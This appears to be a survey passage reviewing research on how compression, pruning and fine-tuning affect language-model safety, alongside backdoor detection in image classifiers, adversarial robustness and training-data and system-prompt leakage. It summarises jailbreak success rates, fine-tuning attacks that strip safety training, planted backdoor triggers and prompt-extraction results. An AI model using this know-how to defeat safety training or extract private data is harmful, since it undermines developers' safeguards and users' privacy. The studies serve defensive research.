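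Tests by Lin and colleagues did not support the ranking of AWQ above GPTQ. At 4 bits, GPTQ had the higher average on five of six models. Even at 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 models by less than 2 points. However, they didn't test toxicity, where the earlier 3-bit model had failed worst, so their results don't yet justify trusting 3-bit models in general.

Lin and colleagues also compared compressed models with small ones trained from scratch. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits needs about 0.75 GB for its weights and scored 63.9 on average. The 0.5-billion-weight version at 16 bits needs 1 GB and scored 51.2. They write that quantized models do better on every dimension, but in their own figures SmolLM2, with 360 million weights, scored 48.6 on privacy, against 40.4 for the compressed Qwen model. As in the 2024 study, a small model can still be the better choice for a particular risk.

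*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) also supports the warning about ability tests. It found that retained performance was a poor guide to safety, fairness and privacy, and that compression affected some abilities much more than others. After Wanda removed half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. With 4-bit GPTQ, it kept nearly all of its knowledge score but 81% of its reasoning score, so even 4-bit quantization can noticeably weaken a model's reasoning.

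*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) gives an even clearer example of how perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can be a misleading guide to bias. Rath and Maliakkal asked models questions that the accompanying text did not contain enough information to answer, and counted how often the models chose the stereotypical answer over "unknown". After Wanda pruning removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotypical answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Gemma-2-9b's perplexity rose by 46.5% with no change in bias.

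Rath and Maliakkal conclude that smarter pruning is more dangerous because it hides the damage. That describes Mistral well, but Phi-3.5 gave far fewer stereotypical answers after 50% pruning with Wanda than after magnitude pruning. Their pruning also saved no storage or time on Apple hardware, because it left zeros scattered through the model instead of arranging them in a pattern such as 2:4. They also cite a study by Hua and colleagues in which quantization switched up to 21% of responses between biased and unbiased but barely changed overall bias scores.

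### Other ways to save computation

Low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with thinner ones, as in the first section's example of low dimensionality. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used three such methods to halve the size of Llama 2 13B. The compressed models revealed less of their training data but leaked more personal details from conversations, both when asked directly and when first shown examples of polite refusals. Accuracy on ethical questions fell by up to 40% when the prompt included no examples, and fairness worsened under two of the three methods.

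Asante and colleagues also report that adversarial robustness generally improved. This may be partly because they measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to altered inputs, and a model that does worse on clean inputs has less accuracy to lose.

Mild compression can make a model harder to jailbreak. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) combined 225 malicious tasks with ten jailbreak prompts and found that Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna refused more often after moderate pruning with Wanda. Mistral hardly changed, and heavier pruning seemed to weaken safety. *Compressed but Compromised?* similarly reports more resistance after 10–30% pruning or quantization down to 4 bits, and less after stronger compression. These results agree with the finding that 4 bits is usually safe, but they are a weak argument for pruning, because removing 10–30% of the weights without a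 regular pattern saves little on most hardware.

Developers can also leave the weights at full precision and train a model to write shorter reasoning traces. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. Training with a method called L1 lowered the share of harmful requests the model handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%. Its multilingual score rose by 2.3 points, and it became better at indicating when the text didn't answer a question. Just adding "Be concise." to the system prompt lowered the share of harmful requests handled safely to 63.0%.

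Zeng and colleagues report that their safety-aware training method shortens reasoning by 19.3%, though it lost 3.8 points on Qwen3-8B. They also propose a score that combines trustworthiness with the reduction in length, but it can rate models too favorably. The share of harmful requests handled safely fell by 10 percentage points in one shortened version of QwQ-32B, which still counted as a slight net gain.

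### Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge

Quantization can undo machine unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods that make a model forget chosen texts while protecting its other abilities. (They are not the Zhang and Wang of Forget-Me-Not.) On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

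The cause is rounding. To protect the model's other abilities, unlearning usually changes each weight very slightly. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 in the group whose largest weight is 0.8. At 4 bits both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. At 8 bits the steps are small enough to keep the two values distinct. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that, for two standard methods, less than 1% of the updated weights had moved by at least half a 4-bit step.

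One test scored how closely a model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the real text. The original model scored 99.8. One unlearning method reduced this to 13.0, about the level of a model that had never trained on the novels, but 4-bit quantization raised it to 75.6. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, 4-bit quantization is attractive because it keeps a model close to the original. That closeness is a drawback here, because the original model could reproduce the novels.

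The team's remedy, SURE, makes larger changes but confines them to the parts of the network most involved in the material to be forgotten. With SURE, the same method scored 16.4 after 4-bit quantization. But the model scored only 35.5 on related knowledge it was supposed to keep, compared with 51.3 without SURE. Combined with another unlearning method, SURE reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization.

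In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) train small added matrices and merge them into the model before quantizing it. This allows larger changes with less harm to other abilities. In their best case on the novels, the 4-bit model's score on retained knowledge rose from 50.2 to 58.1, and its text-matching score fell from 41.2 to 20.3. On news articles, the same combination reproduced more of the forgotten text than ordinary unlearning did. The experiment is also a weak test of whether forgetting survives quantization, because 4-bit quantization brought back little in the models unlearned the ordinary way, several of which had not forgotten much to begin with.

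Later methods look more promising. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a way to train the model so that small shifts in its weights, including those from rounding, do not undo the forgetting. The method consistently reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge at 4 bits. Forgetting also survived 4-bit quantization in tests of *KUDA* (2026) and of the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), although KUDA's models lost some general ability. With any of these methods, developers must rerun the forgetting tests on the quantized model, and if they release the full-precision weights, they cannot control how other people quantize them.

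## How to check a model for fragility, planted backdoors and leaked data

A model can do well on accuracy tests and still be easy to fool, contain behaviour that someone planted during training, or reveal its training data. Wang has co-authored papers on all three problems. Most of the experiments on fooling and backdoors use image classifiers, which are far smaller than the language models in the previous section.

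### Lottery tickets

Several of the papers start from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018): large networks contain small subnetworks that train just as well alone. The usual search goes as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights and train it.
2. Set the smallest remaining weights to zero, often 20% of them.
3. Return the surviving weights to their starting values.
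4. Train again, and repeat until the network is small enough.

Ten rounds of pruning 20% of the remaining weights leave about 11% of the original weights. Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, that learned faster than the full network and scored higher on test data. But finding them requires training the full network first, then retraining after every round. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scale as open problems.

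### Whether pruning makes a network easier to fool

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)$$

For each image x with label y, the inner step looks for the change δ that most increases the loss L, without altering any pixel's value by more than Δ. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss.

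In *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, Gui and colleagues (2019) asked whether compression undermines this kind of robustness. Zhangyang Wang is the fifth of the paper's six authors. Networks pruned without adversarial training stayed accurate on clean images but did badly under attack, and the team attributed this weakness to compression. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it has no uncompressed network trained without adversarial training. Such networks are also easy to fool, so the results don't show how much of the weakness came from pruning.

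The team's other finding, that compression works best when it happens during adversarial training, is better supported. Their method, ATMC, prunes and quantizes together by limiting the number of nonzero weights and the number of different values those weights can take. It also rewrites each weight matrix as UV + C, where U, V and C are mostly zeros.

In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. With 0.5% of the weights left, ATMC's network classified 75.7% of clean images and 48.8% of attacked ones correctly. Adversarial training followed by pruning and more adversarial training gave 73.0% and 45.7%. With 0.1% of the weights left, ATMC's accuracy fell to 56.8% on clean images and 36.1% on attacked ones.

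Pruning might even reduce overfitting in adversarial training. When this training runs for a long time, a network's accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. In *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, with Wang as last author, argue that sparsity reduces this overfitting because a network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise. They also report that their sparse networks settle in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the error only slightly.

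They tried two approaches. Robust Bird trains normally for a few epochs (passes through the data) until the set of largest weights stops changing, then starts adversarial training on the subnetwork those weights form. Flying Bird starts with a random sparse network and repeatedly removes the smallest weights and adds connections where the loss gradient is largest. A variant, Flying Bird+, also removes more connections when it detects overfitting and adds more when learning stalls.

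The table gives results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images.

| Network | Best accuracy under attack (%) | Final accuracy under attack (%) | Gap (points) | Training computation (% of dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 100 |
| Smaller dense network, 80% fewer weights | 49.0 | 44.2 | 21.7 | 9 |
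| Robust Bird, 80% sparsity | 50.2 | 46.1 | 23.4 | 27 |
| Flying Bird+, 80% sparsity | 51.7 | 47.5 | 23.9 | 16 |
| Smaller dense network, 90% fewer weights | 46.8 | 45.5 | 13.9 | 3 |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparsity | 50.9 | 49.3 | 15.2 | 9 |

The gap alone is a poor measure of success, because a network can close it just by learning the training images less well. The smaller dense networks have the narrowest gaps but are also the least robust at their best. Flying Bird+ clearly beats the dense network at the end of training, but a developer who saves the dense network at its peak already gets 51.1%, and sparsity adds at most 0.6 points to that. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the dense ResNet-18's best result was slightly ahead of every sparse one.

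The main remaining benefit is less computation. But that saving is measured in arithmetic operations, and irregular pruning like this may save much less time.

Other ways of making training more efficient can make a model less secure. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) compared image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch classified an image correctly for an average of 3.58 steps of a gradual attack, but one that started from pretrained weights and used less task data did so for only 1.00. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 14.03 and 3.64. They did not test pruning in these experiments, so the result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, but it does mean that equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal robustness.

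### Making safety training survive fine-tuning

Language models are also fragile in another way. When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and someone else then fine-tunes it, the model loses some of those refusals, even if the new data is harmless. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, with Wang as fifth of six authors) applies Wang's low-dimensionality idea to this problem.

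They subtract the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. The difference, ΔW, is the change that safety training made. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits it into directions ordered by strength. The team found that fine-tuning reduces the share of the total change that lies in the strongest directions, and that models which lose more of this share also tend to lose more safety. LoX therefore exaggerates those directions before anyone fine-tunes the model:

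$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

Proj_k keeps the k strongest directions, and α sets the size of the boost. The team chooses the smallest k that brings the base model's attack success rate within one percentage point of the safety-trained model's. For their main Llama 2 7B model, six directions were enough. Setting α to 1.25 makes the change along those six directions 2.25 times as large, without further training.

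The next table shows how often that model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning. SafeInst is an existing defence that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence (%) | LoX (%) | SafeInst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Identity Shifting (an attack on the model's persona) | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
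| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63 | 9 | 57 |

SafeInst does better on three of the five, but it requires whoever does the fine-tuning to cooperate. LoX suits a developer who releases the weights and can't control what others do with them. The model remains nearly as useful after LoX, with accuracy on the mathematics problems falling from 37.1% to 36.5%.

LoX does not work reliably across models, however. On a Llama 2 model with about a third as much safety training, it raised the Identity Shifting attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only 3 points, to 77% or 66% depending on the amount of safety training. One Mistral model produced nonsense until the team reduced α to 0.5. The measurements are also noisy. The paper gives both 33% and 47% for what appears to be the same test, in which the less safety-trained Llama was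 fine-tuned on mathematics without LoX.

### Finding a planted backdoor

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker can add a small coloured patch to 1% of the training pictures and label them all "airplane". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures normally but labels any picture with the patch an airplane. Accuracy tests don't detect this because the test pictures don't contain the patch.

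Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Quarantine*, another paper with Wang as last author, that a backdoor can still work in a network pruned so heavily that its ordinary accuracy is gone. In one network with about 0.05% of its weights left, the trigger still worked 94.5% of the time, but accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images had dropped to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that linking one patch to one answer is a much simpler task than telling ten kinds of object apart, so it needs far fewer weights.

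The check has these steps:

1. Prune the network in rounds, retraining it on the original training set, which may be poisoned. Keep a copy at each level of sparsity.
2. Fine-tune each copy for ten more steps on the same data.
3. Blend the weights of the two versions in different proportions and measure the training error of each blend.
4. Calculate the Trojan score, which is the worst blend's error minus the average error of the two versions:

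$$S=\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]}E\big(\alpha\phi_1+(1-\alpha)\phi_2\big)-\frac{E(\phi_1)+E(\phi_2)}{2}$$

5. Look for a peak in the score at extreme sparsity. If there is one, take the network at the peak as the subnetwork that holds the backdoor.
6. For every class, search for the smallest patch that makes this subnetwork assign images to that class. A class that needs an unusually small patch is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger.

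In step 4, φ₁ is the pruned network, φ₂ is the fine-tuned copy and E is the training error. If the two networks have errors of 0.85 and 0.65 and the worst blend of them has an error of 0.90, the score is 0.15. Ten steps of fine-tuning should change a clean network little, so its score should stay near zero. In a poisoned network, those steps weaken the backdoor, so the two versions differ more and the score rises.

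Step 6 works even if the starting images are random noise, so the person checking needs no clean images. The table compares triggers recovered from the isolated subnetwork with those an existing method recovers from the whole network.

| Dataset and trigger | Recovered trigger works, whole network (%) | Recovered trigger works, isolated subnetwork (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, grey patch | 71.4 | 91.2 |
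| CIFAR-10, coloured patch | 48.0 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 9.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100, coloured patch | 13.8 | 98.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet, coloured patch | 9.8 (wrong target class) | 98.7 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, coloured patch | 54.0 | 98.9 |
| YouTube Faces, coloured patch | 6.2 (wrong target class) | 67.0 |
| MNIST digits, coloured patch | 100 | 100 |

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, so a person checking the data is less likely to notice them. Recovery was still nearly perfect in the run shown, but when the team repeated the search ten times, it failed to find the right subnetwork in three. On clean data, two of ten runs produced a misleading peak. Step 6 offers some protection against such false alarms, since no class stood out in an example with an unpoisoned network. The method also failed against WaNet, which warps the whole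 image, until the team switched off the random noise in that attack.

Chen and colleagues present the check as a tool for organisations that distribute models. It suits them better than their users, because someone who downloads a model rarely has its training data. The check is also slow, because pruning 20% of the remaining weights per round takes about 34 rounds to get down to 0.05%. Pruning all at once also worked in one comparison, and would take much less computation.

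All these networks choose from a fixed list of classes, which makes step 6 possible. A language model can produce any text, so the same search would need another way to narrow down what the attacker wanted.

### Testing whether a model leaks its training data

There are two common tests for leaks. An extraction attack tries to get the model to reproduce training data. A membership inference attack predicts whether a particular item was in the training set. Researchers often score it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training item above a random outside item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

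In *Shake to Leak* (2024), Li, Hong and colleagues, with Wang as last author, found that fine-tuning an image generator can make it leak more of its original training data. They worked with Stable Diffusion v1.1 and pictures of 40 celebrities. Fine-tuning on synthetic pictures of the targeted person raised the AUC from 0.712 to as much as 0.766, and increased the number of training pictures they could extract from almost none to an average of 15.8 per person.

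The kind of fine-tuning matters, since training on unrelated pictures lowered the AUC to 0.682. The rise in membership inference is also less alarming at a strict threshold. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of pictures from outside the training set, it identified 17.5% of the training pictures, up from 16.7%. The extraction result is more worrying, though the paper gives two different limits for counting a picture as a match, 0.1 and 0.15.

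A company that lets customers fine-tune its image generator should therefore repeat its leak tests after the fine-tuning. Concept forgetting could reduce how much data can be extracted, but researchers have often restored erased concepts.

In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit of privacy attacks and defences for language models. (This is a different Li, and Wang is the tenth of 13 authors.) They first tested Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Larger models completed more of the real email addresses in the Enron company's messages. They almost never completed invented addresses in the same format, so the correct completions came from memorisation.

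In Llama 2, size had a modest effect on extraction, which rose from 3.5% at 7 billion weights to 4.6% at 70 billion. But the larger model was harder to jailbreak. Automatically written attack prompts succeeded 58.9% of the time against it and 72.4% against the smaller one.

The type of data made more difference. After fine-tuning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Llama 2 7B completed 19.2% of locations, 10.4% of names and 6.7% of dates. Before fine-tuning, all three rates were below 3%. Locations may be easier to complete because the surrounding text often mentions the country.

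The paper is inconsistent about where in a text the risk is highest. In the introduction, the team advises developers to focus on the beginnings of sentences, but in the fine-tuned model, 24.4% of locations leaked from the end of a sample and only 7.7% from the front, so the advice looks like a mistake.

Training methods that save computation can increase data leaks as well as fragility. Liu and colleagues trained one face classifier on a small set of especially informative pictures and another on a larger set of less informative ones, and the two were nearly equally accurate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, one membership attack identified 1.51% of the first model's training pictures and 0.32% of the second's. Both rates are low, and some of the difference may come from the size of the sets, because each picture has more influence in a small one.

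### Differential privacy and DP-OPT

Besides testing for leaks, developers can limit them mathematically with differential privacy: adding or removing any one person's record may change the probability of any result only slightly. For a training procedure M and two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, it requires

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of possible results S, with δ very small. A smaller ε means stronger protection. During training, developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise.

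Li and colleagues measured the downside by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the court cases in three ways. Scrubbing means removing names and other identifying details before training.

| Protection | Perplexity (lower is better) | Membership inference AUC | Private details extracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.53 | 0.979 | 24.2 |
| Scrubbing | 14.01 | 0.870 | 4.0 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 8.02 | 0.509 | 3.2 |

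The team concludes that both defences degrade the model. Scrubbing raised perplexity by 86%, while differential privacy raised it by only 6.5% and protected better. But the formal guarantee of differential privacy is weak at this setting. With ε at 8, one person's record could make a result almost 3,000 times more likely. The good protection in the table is therefore mostly evidence about the particular attacks tested.

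Companies often put private instructions or examples in a system prompt, and these can leak too. Li and colleagues recovered 80.7% of GPT-4's test prompts almost word for word. Adding an instruction to keep the prompt secret reduced this to 79.3% at best.

*DP-OPT* (2023), which Wang co-authored, addresses this by making the prompt safer to reveal. A small model learns from the private examples and writes a prompt under differential privacy, which a larger model elsewhere then uses. For example, a hospital could turn its patient records into general instructions for sorting medical notes without sending the records to the company that runs the larger model.

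The guarantee covers only the examples used to create the prompt. When the hospital later submits a new patient's note, the larger model still receives it in full, and models can infer a lot from such text. In a test by Li and colleagues on invented online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified personal attributes such as age and occupation within three guesses 87.1% of the time.
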